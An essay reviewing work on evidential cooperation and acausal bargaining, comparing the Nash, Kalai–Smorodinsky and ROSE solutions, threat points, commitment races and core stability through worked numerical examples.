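Oesterheld argued that agents who favour their own values in the weights leave gains unclaimed, but did not prove it. Treutlein proves it for cases where utilities are additively separable and each agent's options have a smooth boundary. If everyone maximizes some weighted sum of utilities, the outcome is Pareto optimal only if they all use the same weights. Multiplying all of one agent's weights by the same number makes no difference.

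The loss is easy to calculate in Treutlein's resource example. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's goals gives her one unit of utility, while r units spent by either person on Bob's goals give him √(2r). Alice's utility has a weight of 1 throughout.

| Weight on Bob's utility | Alice spends on Bob's goals | Bob spends on Bob's goals | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
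|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice uses 1.5, Bob uses 2.5 | 1.125 | 3.125 | 10.75 | 4 |
| Both use 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |

When Alice and Bob each favour their own goals, Alice loses a quarter of a unit and Bob gains nothing from her loss. With a common weight, they each spend the same amount on Bob's goals, although Alice has twice Bob's resources, because equal spending makes their exchange rates equal.

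If the boundaries have kinks, slightly different weights can lead to the same choice, so the parties' weights may not have to match exactly. The converse of the theorem holds even with kinks: agents who all use the same positive weights always reach a Pareto optimal outcome.

But many sets of common weights are possible, and each may lead to a different division. In the $1-for-$5 game, no set of weights singles out an intermediate payment such as $2.25, because every dollar Bob sends costs him a dollar and gives Alice a dollar. If he counts her dollars for more than his own, he should send all he has, and if he counts them for less, he should send nothing. If he counts them equally, every payment is equally good.

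### Setting the weights by variance

Utility has no natural unit, so giving everyone's utility a weight of 1 is not necessarily impartial. If Alice multiplies all her utilities by 100, her own choices stay the same, but her utilities count 100 times as much in any total. Oesterheld therefore considers ways of putting everyone's utilities on a common scale before adding them.

One familiar method rescales each agent's utilities to run from 0 for her worst outcome to 1 for her best. Oesterheld objects that some agents would do better by not joining the compromise. For example, a millionaire who compromises with a beggar this way devotes half her fortune to his wishes and gets little in return. A similar problem arises if one agent cares mainly about an outcome that is rarely attainable, while another rates every outcome as simply good or bad. Most decisions change the first agent's rescaled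 utility very little and the second's a lot, so the compromise nearly always serves the second.

Oesterheld also gives an evidential reason for avoiding such scales. If Alice adopts one because she knows it favours her, her choice gives her little evidence about the choices of people who know it harms them. She then has little influence over the people whose help she wants.

Oesterheld calls variance normalization a promising direction for further research. This method rescales the players' utility functions so that each has the same variance (average squared distance from the mean) across the possible outcomes. Owen Cotton-Barratt showed that, under certain assumptions, only this compromise gives every player the same voting power.

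Treutlein replies with an example where the method harms one player. Each player has two options, and their utilities add up as follows.

| What they do | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 1's distance from average | Player 2's distance from average | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both serve their own interests | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Only player 1 switches | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
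| Only player 2 switches | −3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Both switch | −4 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

If the four outcomes are equally likely, player 1's average is −2 and player 2's is 1. Both have a variance of 2.5, so we can add the distances without rescaling them. The total is highest when only player 1 switches. Player 1 then gets −1, but would have gotten 0 by refusing to compromise.

The method can leave a player worse off even when a mutually beneficial deal exists, so using it only in such cases would not solve the problem. That restriction would exclude this example, where no outcome gives player 1 more than 0. But suppose player 1 can give up 1 unit to provide player 2 with 3, and player 2 can give up 0.2 to provide player 1 with 0.5. Player 2's utility varies about 2.7 times as widely as player 1's, so the method treats one unit for player 1 as equal to about 2.7 for player 2. It recommends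 that both help, which leaves player 1 at −0.5 and player 2 at 2.8. If player 1 instead helped with a probability of only 25%, both players would expect to gain, player 1 by 0.25 and player 2 by 0.55.

Oesterheld argues for sometimes accepting a loss. Two agents will share cake from a machine that makes only one flavour, and they don't yet know which. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. Each can either take one cake or send the other agent 1.2 cakes. If they count a cake of the less-liked flavour as 1 unit and agree in advance to maximize the total, all the cake will go to whoever prefers the flavour. Each expects 0.5 × 2.2 × 2 = 2.2 units, compared with 1.5 if they both keep their own cake. If they then learn that the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 gets nothing, though it would have had 1 unit without the deal, and an updateless agent still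 goes through with it.

Treutlein answers that even updateless agents have some beliefs when they commit, and the deal has to be worthwhile given those beliefs. The cake deal meets this condition because both agents expected to gain when they made it. In Treutlein's example, the players know their positions from the start, so player 1 never has a reason to join.

This objection is convincing, and Oesterheld's own criterion supports it. Oesterheld proposes that a neutral compromise should give everyone the same expected gain, but variance normalization doesn't guarantee any gain. Equal gains require comparing one person's utility with another's, but Oesterheld points out that a mistake in that comparison only changes who gains most, and everyone still gains something.

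### The case for the Nash solution

Treutlein prefers to choose an outcome directly and work out the weights afterwards. One way to do this is to list conditions, or *axioms*, that any reasonable rule should meet, and see which rules are left. The Nash solution is the only one that meets all of these:

- Nobody ends up worse off than with no deal.
- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- The outcome doesn't depend on the units or the zero point of anyone's utility.
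- The outcome doesn't depend on which party has which name.
- If some options disappear that the parties would not have chosen anyway, their choice stays the same.

The $1-for-$5 game shows how these conditions pick out one deal. The last condition lets Alice and Bob ignore any transfer that one of them would refuse. Alice can count her gains in half-cents, since units don't matter. The acceptable deals then form a straight line from 0 for Alice and 50 for Bob to 50 for Alice and 0 for Bob. Their positions are mirror images, and names don't matter, so each should get 25. Alice gains that amount, 12.5 cents, if Bob sends $2.25. Equal gains of 16.7 cents violate the condition about units, because equalizing the numbers would change the transfer to $2.40 if Bob counted each of his dollars as two units of utility.

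The economist Terje Lensberg proposed replacing the last condition with another, which Treutlein finds very appealing for larger groups. If some parties keep what a solution gives them and the rest renegotiate over what remains, the rest should arrive at the same division again. Together with the conditions on Pareto optimality, units and names, this condition also leaves only the Nash solution.

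A second line of support comes from models of haggling. In one version of Ariel Rubinstein's model, the parties take turns making offers, and each refusal carries some chance, say 10%, that the talks collapse. Whoever makes the first offer has to give the other party at least 90% of what that party would get by refusing and making the next offer. The party that goes first therefore gets 1/1.9, or about 53%, of its highest possible gain. Bob sends $2.26 if Alice goes first and $2.24 if he does. As the chance of collapse approaches zero, the advantage of going first does too, and both payments approach $2.25.

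Alice and Bob can't haggle, but each can work out how haggling would end. Treutlein hopes that bargaining without contact gives similar results to ordinary bargaining, but nobody has shown this in general.

The resource example shows the Nash solution at work when returns diminish. With no deal, Alice spends all 10 of her units on her own goals and Bob spends all 5 of his on his own, which gives them utilities of 10 and √10, or about 3.16. Let A and B be the amounts that Alice and Bob spend on Alice's goals. The Nash solution maximizes

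(A + B − 10) × (√(2(10 − A)) + √(2(5 − B)) − √10)

Equal exchange rates require Alice and Bob to spend the same amount on Bob's goals. If that amount is y, then A = 10 − y and B = 5 − y. The product becomes (5 − 2y) × (2√(2y) − √10), which is highest when y is about 1.85.

| | No deal | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Alice spends on her own goals | 10 | 8.15 |
| Bob spends on Alice's goals | 0 | 3.15 |
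| Alice's utility | 10 | 11.31 |
| Bob's utility | 3.16 | 3.84 |

They can derive the common weights from this outcome. At y = 1.85, giving Bob one more unit of utility lowers Alice's by about 1.92 units, so both are maximizing her utility plus 1.92 times his.

Treutlein's calculation assumes that both will comply. Alice gives up 1.85 to get 3.15, so she needs an influence of more than 0.59. Bob gives up 1.24 to get 1.92, so he needs more than 0.65. If either has less, they should include influence in the gains before multiplying them, as in the dollar game, which leads to a smaller deal.

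### Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky

In the resource example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives almost exactly the same result as Nash's rule if each party's best outcome is taken from the deals both would accept. The two rules differ more when a limit reduces the most one side could gain. Suppose Bob has only $2.30, Alice has to pay her whole dollar or nothing, and neither can use a lottery. Alice's maximum gain falls from 25 cents to 15, while Bob could still gain up to 50 cents. Nash's rule still gives $2.25, because the limit removes only transfers that the rule would not have selected. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives $2.19, where each party gets 62.5% of its maximum gain.

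Supporters of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution consider it fairer because a party with better prospects should do better. Treutlein disagrees and thinks that fairness between two parties means dividing the gains equally or according to power, and that an equal division makes sense only if they share a currency such as money. In larger groups, it also matters that nobody gains a lot while contributing little.

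Treutlein's main objection concerns parties who share a goal. In the example, players 1 and 2 want the same thing and player 3 wants something else. Without a deal, their utilities are 2, 2 and 1. Cooperation produces one extra unit to divide between the two goals, and anything that goes to the shared goal benefits players 1 and 2 equally.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2 | 2 | 1 |
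| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Nash | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Each player could gain at most one unit, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them half a unit, and the goal shared by players 1 and 2 gets half of the surplus. The Nash solution maximizes g × g × (1 − g), where g is the fraction of the surplus that goes to the shared goal, which gives g = 2/3. Treutlein thinks two thirds is right because three players with separate goals would have received a third each, and players 1 and 2 shouldn't get less because they share a goal.

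One could reply that a person with unusual goals shouldn't get less just because others agree. If 99 players shared one goal and one player had a different goal, the Nash solution would give the common goal 99% of the surplus. That might be reasonable if everyone contributed equally, but it would be harder to justify if the player with the different goal had produced half of the surplus. Treutlein acknowledges this flaw in the axiom about names, which ignores how much each party contributes.

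The example fits well with how Treutlein handles uncertainty about who exists. In that version of the Nash solution, each type of agent gets a weight equal to its prior probability. A type with a probability of two thirds then has the same weight as two of the three players above combined. Splitting one type into two identical types with the same total probability doesn't change the solution.

Treutlein also cites the wider literature in favor of the Nash solution. With more than two parties, the known axioms for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution look contrived, and fewer models of haggling lead to it. Google Scholar searches consistently turned up more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution, though Treutlein concedes that Nash's fame and earlier publication may partly explain this.

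### Whether strangers would find the same rule

Those searches matter because Alice has to use the rule Bob will use. A *focal point* (or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling) is a choice that people make without communicating because it stands out and they expect it to stand out to others.

A variation in Oesterheld on one of Hofstadter's puzzles shows how valuable such a point can be. Twenty people each decide whether to send in their names. If exactly five do, those five get $1 billion each; otherwise nobody gets anything. If nothing distinguishes the people from one another, their best strategy is for each to send in their name with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20% of the time. But if each invitation has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back, they can each decide, before looking, to reply only if their number is between 1 and 5. If they all think of that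 rule, they succeed every time.

The numbers 1 to 5 are focal points for people who count from 1. Many other focal points are conventions, like driving on the right, and Oesterheld notes that strangers across the universe share no conventions. But they may share mathematics, so Treutlein suggests that maximizing the product of gains is a simple enough rule that many of them would discover it early and come to treat it as a focal point.

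This assumes a lot about the strangers. They must describe what they want with numbers whose differences are meaningful, as agents who maximize expected utility do. An agent who can only rank outcomes has no gains to multiply. The strangers must also care about the same axioms. Human economists produced the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution 25 years after Nash's paper, but another species could easily discover the two solutions in the opposite order.

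Even human writers on acausal trade don't all choose the same rule. Finnveden proposes equal gains for a game in which the Nash solution would give $2.25. Both parties in that game count their gains in dollars, so an equal division may well stand out more than the one that maximizes the product of their gains. The Nash solution is a stronger candidate when the parties share no unit, as with Treutlein's agents who want entirely different things, because equal gains then have no clear meaning.

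Agreeing on the name of a rule may not be enough either. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives $2.25 when each party's best outcome is chosen only from deals that both would accept. Treutlein's definition chooses it from all feasible outcomes, including those in which only one side gives anything. If Bob has $5, each party's best expected gain is then $2.50 and the rule gives $2.33. If he has $10, the rule gives $2.40, although he would never send $10.

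The Nash solution is less sensitive to such details, but its result depends on what each party believes. In the dollar game, the transfer is halfway between Alice's lower limit and Bob's upper one, or (1/c_AB + 5 × c_BA)/2. If both influences are 0.6 instead of 0.5, the transfer rises only from $2.25 to $2.33. If Alice's influence is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.3, it falls to $1.31. Small errors change the result only slightly, because the solution varies continuously with the options and the no-deal outcome. But large disagreements about who influences whom would leave the parties with very different terms. They also have to agree on what would happen without a deal, which is a difficult question.

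Treutlein's argument assumes that if Alice looks for plausible axioms and finds some, Bob will look for them too and find the same ones. Treutlein judges this psychologically plausible but lists its justification among the open problems. The folk theorem does little to justify the assumption, since it would equally support a shared belief that everyone follows some other mutually beneficial rule.

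Agents who fail to find the same rule don't always lose much. In the resource example, suppose Alice acts on the acceptable deal that is best for her, and Bob acts on the one that is best for him. She spends 1.25 units on his goals, and he spends 2.5 on hers. Alice gains 1.25 and Bob gains 0.65, which is close to the 1.31 and 0.68 they would have gained from the Nash solution. Because returns diminish, Bob benefits a lot from Alice's first units of help and loses comparatively little when she holds back the rest.

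Linear trade-offs leave less room for error, and parties can agree on the outcome yet fail to reach it. In an example from Treutlein, each of two players can provide any pair of utilities that adds up to 1. Both aim for the Nash solution, which gives them 1 each, but they follow different versions of the deal and end up with 2.5 and −0.5.

The total is 2 in either case, so the mismatch moves utility from one player to the other without destroying any. Treutlein proves more generally that when utilities are additive, parties who act on different ways of reaching the same Pareto optimal outcome still get a Pareto optimal result. If the boundary of the combined options has no straight stretches, there is only one way to reach each such outcome, so this mismatch cannot arise. Without additivity, a mismatch can also waste utility, as when six people send in their names for a prize that requires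 exactly five.

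## Fallbacks, threats and third parties who lose

Every bargaining rule in the last section measures gains from the *disagreement point*, which is the outcome for every party if nobody follows a deal. This fallback affects the terms of a deal even if it never happens. Suppose Alice and Bob can divide $10 under a binding contract. If each would otherwise have nothing, the Nash bargaining solution gives them $5 each. If Alice would otherwise have $4 and Bob would have nothing, they split the $6 gain equally, so Alice gets $7 and Bob gets $3.

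Negotiators can often foresee what will happen if talks fail. In ECL, agents don't talk and each acts on its beliefs about what the others will do, so Treutlein finds it unclear which outcome should count as having no deal. The obvious candidate is the outcome where everyone pursues their own values. If utilities are additive, this fallback is well defined, because the best thing each agent can do for its own values in its part of the universe doesn't depend on what anyone does elsewhere. Finnveden's joint-policy procedure also compares outcomes against this fallback, although Finnveden warns that it may be the wrong comparison.

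### Nash's threat point

In 1953 Nash proposed a different fallback. Each party decides in advance what it will do if there is no agreement, knowing that this will affect the agreement. The *threat point* is the outcome of these plans when neither party could get a better deal by changing its own plan. Treutlein gives an example, shown here with descriptive names for the actions. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

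| | Bob cooperates | Bob suits himself | Bob attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Alice suits herself | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If both suit themselves, they get 3 each. With that fallback, the Nash solution is for both to cooperate, which gives them 4 each. But Bob can get more by planning to attack if there is no deal. Attacking instead of suiting himself would lower his payoff by 1 and Alice's by 6. Her best plan in response is still to suit herself, so the threat point is −3 for her and 2 for him.

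With this fallback, the Nash bargaining solution has Alice always cooperate, while Bob cooperates a quarter of the time and otherwise does what he prefers. Alice gets 2.5 and Bob gets 4.75. Alice's payoff is 5.5 more than her fallback of −3, but less than the 3 she would have had if both had ignored the possibility of a deal.

Nash supported the threat point with axioms, including that a party can never benefit from having fewer strategies. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor rejects a close relative of this axiom in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If one car was built without a steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. Giving that driver a steering wheel makes her worse off, because her opponent can now insist that she swerve some of the time.

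Diffractor mainly objects that a fallback based on threats rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. Suppose Bob finds a way to do Alice $1,000 of harm at no cost to himself. If they split the benefit of avoiding it equally, he can charge her $500 for not using it, and he could charge more for a worse threat. Diffractor prefers a fallback in which each party's action is its best response to the other's. If there were no deal, Bob would want to act in his own interest, but he would regret having to attack. Many games have several such fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose among them, but when utilities are additive there is essentially only one.

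A commenter on the post objects that an updateless agent chooses a whole policy at once. If a policy of attacking whenever bargaining fails leads to better deals, such an agent has a reason to adopt it. The commenter suggests that the fallback should be whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down, but acknowledges that nobody observes the conflicts that bargaining prevents. This problem is worse for acausal traders, who never observe a breakdown at all.

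### Threats without contact

Treutlein says coercion should not matter to ECL because nobody makes explicit threats. The threat point also assumes that Bob can commit to an attack he wouldn't want to carry out, which humans often can't do. And if rational agents refuse to give in to coercion, they shouldn't use a threatened outcome as the baseline for measuring their gains.

Threats might still affect the terms in another way, if distant agents choose terms by working out how haggling between them would end. Alice gets 2.5 if the imagined negotiators can threaten each other and 4 if they can't. The dependency-equilibrium test doesn't exclude the deal that is worse for Alice either. Treutlein proves that the Nash solution measured from the threat point always passes the test, because an agent can coherently believe that any departure from the deal would be a sign that the threats are being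 carried out.

In the example, Alice should accept 2.5 only if her refusal would be evidence that Bob attacks. Suppose she is sure to get 2.5 if she accepts, but if she refuses and suits herself, she gets −3 if Bob attacks and 3 if he suits himself. Refusing is better if the probability of an attack is below one in twelve. A small suspicion would therefore be enough to make her give in, so the source of that suspicion matters a great deal.

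If Bob can predict Alice, he has a reason to threaten her only if he foresees that she will give in, so a firm policy of refusing protects her as long as he takes it into account. If their decisions are linked by resemblance instead, Bob isn't responding to her policy. But if Alice lets imagined threats set the terms, that is evidence that agents like her do the same, including some who could threaten her. She might gain from this if she can usually make the stronger threat, but she has little reason to expect that if she doesn't know how her power compares with that of distant strangers.

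### Racing to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a related danger for agents who choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver's best response is to swerve. Similarly, an agent that commits first can dictate terms to one that commits later, so both have a reason to commit before they have thought things through.

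Alice has moved first if Bob has learned about her commitment by the time he makes his own, regardless of clock time. Agents in different galaxies could therefore be in a commitment race if each can work out what the other is like. Kokotajlo considers acausal bargaining especially dangerous because the others base their decisions on what an agent actually thinks, so it can't bluff.

If both commit without knowing what the other has committed to, their commitments may clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash solution is bullying, and the other thinks the same of demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war. Commitments can clash just as easily in the $1-for-$5 game, though the stakes are lower. In the version where Bob has only $2.30, the two solutions differ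 by six cents. If Alice has committed to paying only if Bob sends at least the Nash amount of $2.25, and Bob has committed to sending no more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky amount of $2.19, they can't trade at all.

ECL probably doesn't involve such a race. A comment on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a 2024 post about common objections to ECL, suggests that the idea of a race doesn't make much sense in ECL. One reason is that Alice can't get ahead of someone who reasons as she does. If she rushes to commit to the terms that suit her best, she should expect Bob to be rushing to commit to his, and then they reach no deal. Their resemblance gives her a reason to slow down. But if Treutlein is right that working out what to believe about Bob is itself much like mutual prediction, the race could start again.

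*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed that an agent could protect itself by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hoped the scheme could keep a small clash between commitments from escalating into disaster.

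Another approach is to limit the damage when commitments clash. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* on this idea. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Suppose incompatible demands would normally cost each side $10. The two sides could arrange for a clash to cost each of them only $1, while bargaining as if it still cost $10. Neither side then has a reason to demand more than before, and they don't need to agree on what is fair. But agents who have no contact would each have to adopt the arrangement independently.

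### A division that resists threats

Treutlein recommends that future work on fallbacks consider the *ROSE value* (random-order surplus extraction), which Diffractor proposed in 2022. In the simplest case, only Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. She pays him just enough to do what is best for the two of them combined instead of his favourite action. He ends up with what his favourite action would have given him, and she keeps the rest. Both shares stay the same if Bob also has a button that destroys Alice's utility and gives him nothing.

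When both can act, the ROSE value is the average of the result if one of them has the initiative and the result if the other does. Suppose the payoffs in Treutlein's example are in dollars, and Alice and Bob can also pay each other.

1. Alice has the initiative and chooses to suit herself. Bob's best reply would give him $3, so she offers to leave him with $3 if he cooperates instead. That brings their total to $7, so she can claim $4.
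2. Bob guarantees her the $4 but proposes that both of them cooperate, which raises the total to $8. He keeps the other $4.
3. If Bob has the initiative, the same reasoning gives him $4 and leaves $4 for Alice. The average is $4 each.

Bob could use his initiative to attack instead. This would lower the amount he has to leave Alice from $3 to −$3, but also the total from $7 to −$1. He could then claim only $2 instead of $4, so he doesn't attack, and removing the attack from the game would not change the outcome. With the threat point as the fallback, an equal split of the gains would give Alice $1.50 and Bob $6.50.

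The method is weaker against conditional threats. Suppose Bob gains an option that works like suiting himself if Alice cooperates but like attacking if she doesn't. If he has the initiative and uses this option, Alice's best reply is to cooperate and accept $2, so he can claim $5 instead of $4. Averaging the two orders gives him $4.50 and her $3.50. Making the attack a thousand times more harmful would gain him nothing more, because he can never claim more than his own best payoff in the game. Diffractor later reported a candidate method that provably avoids this weakness but still needs a lot of work.

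The ROSE value is less suitable as a focal point for strangers. Without money, the calculation has to use an imaginary currency whose exchange rates depend on the outcome being considered. A single bargaining problem can then have several ROSE solutions, and Diffractor has not proved that every game has at least one.

### Responding to unfair terms

Even if two parties reject threats, they may disagree about what is fair. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) offers a rule for such disagreements. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose Alice is the responder and considers $5 each fair. If she rejects every offer below $5, even a slight disagreement about fairness can leave both players with nothing. But if she accepts any offer, a proposer who can predict this will offer her almost nothing.

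Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If the proposer keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than $5. Yudkowsky suggests accepting an offer of q dollars with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01. The last column shows how often people accepted each offer in one experiment.

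| Alice is offered | She accepts | Proposer expects | Alice expects | People accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% |

People punish low offers much more severely than the rule does. The rule is meant to prevent anyone from gaining by distorting their own view of what is fair. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes a later statement by Yudkowsky that it isn't meant as retaliation, since an unfair offer may be an honest mistake.

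Yudkowsky had stated the principle more generally in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. A player should accept a bargain she considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than under the one she considers fair. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 8 without a deal. Alice thinks the fair outcome is 12 each, while Bob thinks it is 11 for her and 13 for him. They could settle on 10 for her and 11 for him. Each then gets less than the other considers fair, so neither gains by holding out for their own idea of fairness.

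Stuart Armstrong replied in a comment that the players could waste less. If each player gets what the *other* considers that player's fair share, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 12, and neither can raise their own payoff by changing their standard. A second commenter pointed out that Bob's standard would then affect only Alice's payoff, so he could hurt her without lowering his own. Under Yudkowsky's version, hurting her would also lower his own payoff at least a little.

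The rule works only if the other side's offer depends on how Alice would respond. Yudkowsky observes that a follower of CDT or EDT would accept $1 once she had seen the offer. By then, refusing neither causes a better offer nor is evidence of one. Alice therefore has to be updateless or bound to her policy in advance, and the proposer has to be able to predict that policy. Deals between programs that read each other's code can meet these conditions, as can other deals based on mutual prediction.

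In such a deal, Alice's response may have to take a different form, because she and Bob give separately and neither can cancel the other's gift. Suppose that in the $1-for-$5 game each can predict the other's policy perfectly, but not the result of a random draw. Suppose also that Alice considers a $3 transfer fair because it leaves each of them $2 ahead. If Bob sends only $2, she can pay her dollar with a probability just under 80%. Bob's expected gain is then just under 0.8 × $5 − $2 = $2, slightly less than the $2 he would gain by sending $3, and Alice's is about $1.20.

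In ECL, Alice never sees an offer, and Bob doesn't adjust his contribution in response to her policy. She could guess what he considers fair and contribute less if she thinks his standard is skewed, but this would not deter him from using it. The link between their choices restrains them both. If Alice adopts a standard that favours her, that is evidence others are adopting standards that favour them. And if she is harsh towards standards that differ from hers, she should expect others to be harsh towards hers.

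The rule also doesn't solve commitment races. A comment on *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a hypothetical proposer who locked in a low offer before hearing of Alice's policy. Her probabilities can no longer influence that offer, and she has to decide whether to carry out a policy that now only costs her money. The rule assumes that each side already has a standard of fairness and doesn't derive one.

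### A deal that harms a third party

With only two parties, either one can refuse a deal that would leave it worse off. A third party may have no such protection. In a game from Finnveden, Alice, Bob and Carol each have a button. (Finnveden calls the players i, j and k.)

- Alice's button takes $1 from her and $1 from Carol, and gives Bob $3.
- Bob's button takes $1 from him and $1 from Carol, and gives Alice $3.
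- Carol's button takes $1 from her and gives Alice and Bob $1 each.

They can also send one another money.

| Who presses | Alice | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Alice and Bob | $2 | $2 | −$2 | $2 |
| All three | $3 | $3 | −$3 | $3 |

Alice and Bob play the $1-for-$3 game, except that Carol loses $1 each time one of them pays. They can cooperate without her if each one's influence over the other is more than one third.

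Carol would want compensation before she pressed her button. Bringing her back to the $0 she would have if nobody cooperated, while leaving Alice and Bob with the $2 each that they could get without her, would take $4 in total. With all three buttons pressed, there is only $3, and transfers can't add to it. Every arrangement therefore leaves Carol worse off than if nobody cooperated, or leaves Alice or Bob worse off than if they had excluded her.

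Finnveden's procedure, followed to the letter, would choose a policy that gives all three more than they would have without cooperation, such as $1 each. But Alice can reason that if she follows a procedure that includes Bob and ignores Carol, Bob will probably do the same, which is enough to earn her $2. The procedure compares cooperating with acting alone, but Alice's real alternative is a deal with only Bob. Finnveden therefore expects her and Bob to exclude Carol, unless the game is part of a wider setting in which treating people fairly matters. Oesterheld's warning about exclusion would apply in such a setting, since Alice's willingness to gain at Carol's expense would be evidence that others are willing to gain at Alice's.

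Carol might still improve her position. Finnveden suggests she could reason that Alice and Bob will cooperate whatever she does, but that if she helps them, that is evidence that they will send her something. If each sends her 75 cents, they end up with $2.25 each and she loses $1.50 instead of $2. Pressing her button costs her $1 and the transfers are worth $1.50, so she needs an influence of more than two thirds over them. Alice and Bob each give up 75 cents for the $1 they each get when Carol presses her button, so each needs an influence of more than three quarters over her.

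To favor the deal, Carol has to believe that her refusal is evidence against the transfers but not against cooperation between Alice and Bob. Finnveden isn't sure that this belief would be reasonable and doesn't know how to build it into a general procedure. If her refusal were also evidence that Alice and Bob wouldn't cooperate, she would be glad to refuse. The outcome therefore depends on which fallback she has in mind, since the deal leaves her $1.50 worse off than if nobody cooperates but 50 cents better off than if only Alice and Bob do.

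### Deals that no subgroup would leave

In an ordinary bargaining model, if one agent refuses, everyone ends up at the disagreement point. Treutlein considers this unrealistic for ECL, because any group of agents can still follow a smaller deal. A compromise is therefore stable only if it lies in the *core*, the set of outcomes where no subgroup could make a separate deal that is better for all its members. If the deal among all cooperators isn't stable, each agent also has to work out which smaller group to join and whether the other members will pick the same one.

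The Nash solution can fall outside the core. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players choose among the following actions. Each cell shows what an action gives to players 1, 2 and 3, and each player's total payoff is the sum of what everyone's chosen actions give them.

| | Serve own values | Serve players 1 and 2 | Serve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
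| Player 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Player 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | not available |

If all three serve their own values, each gets 3, which is also the threat point. With that threat point, the Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. Player 3 gains the most while contributing nothing to the others. Players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by serving only each other, so they have a reason to leave the three-way deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also unstable here. An outcome in which players 1 and 2 get 5 each and player 3 gets 3 is stable.

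Whether there is a stable outcome in general depends on how outsiders respond when a group breaks away. The standard approach assumes that they respond in the worst way for the group, even if that means carrying out threats. Treutlein also considers a milder assumption, under which outsiders may form any groups and each group may choose any Pareto optimal deal for itself. The departing group still expects the worst of these responses, but nobody hurts others just to punish them. Treutlein uses a theorem of the economist Herbert Scarf to prove that the core is never empty under either assumption if utilities are additive.

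The result fails if outsiders simply pursue their own values, as Carol's game shows. If Carol could count on Alice and Bob to stop cooperating when she refused, she would reject any deal that left her with a loss. Alice and Bob need at least $4 between them, and the three have only $3 to share, so the core is empty. But if she expects Alice and Bob to carry on without her, she can only be sure of losing no more than $2. The core then contains the deal in which Alice and Bob get $2.25 each and Carol loses $1.50.

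Treutlein's own example of an empty core has the same structure, with no side payments. If all three players serve their own values, they get 5, 5 and 15. Player 3 does well because the private projects of players 1 and 2 happen to benefit player 3. But players 1 and 2 also share a goal, and by pursuing it together they can get 8 each, which leaves player 3 with 5. A stable deal would have to give player 3 at least 15, one of the others at least 8 and the remaining player at least 5, and no combination of actions does this. (Treutlein's proof requires 8 for both players 1 and 2, which is more than the definition of the core requires, but the conclusion is the same.) All three could do better than 5, 5 and 15 with a deal that gives them 6, 6 and 17, but players 1 and 2 would abandon it for 8 each.

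Treutlein takes this as strong evidence against a disagreement point where everyone pursues their own values, and proposes another that involves no threats. Each agent's fallback is the most it could get by acting alone if everyone else responded in whichever of the Pareto optimal ways just described is worst for it. In the example with the shared goal, player 3's fallback drops from 15 to 5, because players 1 and 2 might cooperate without player 3. Every player's fallback is now 5, so a stable outcome of 8, 8 and 5 no longer puts anybody below it.

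Changing the fallback is not enough to make the solution stable, although Treutlein presents it as a way to do so. In the earlier example where each player gets 3 alone, the new fallback is still 3 for each, so the Nash solution is as unstable as before. Carol's game has the same problem. The table assumes that everyone does their part and that the Nash solution divides the gains in dollars.

| Fallback for Alice, Bob and Carol | Nash solution | Would Alice and Bob leave? |
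|---|---|---|
| Everyone pursues their own values: $0, $0, $0 | $1, $1, $1 | Yes, for $2 each |
| Treutlein's alternative: $0, $0, −$2 | $1.67, $1.67, −$0.33 | Yes, for $2 each |
| Alice and Bob cooperate without Carol: $2, $2, −$2 | $2.33, $2.33, −$1.67 | No |

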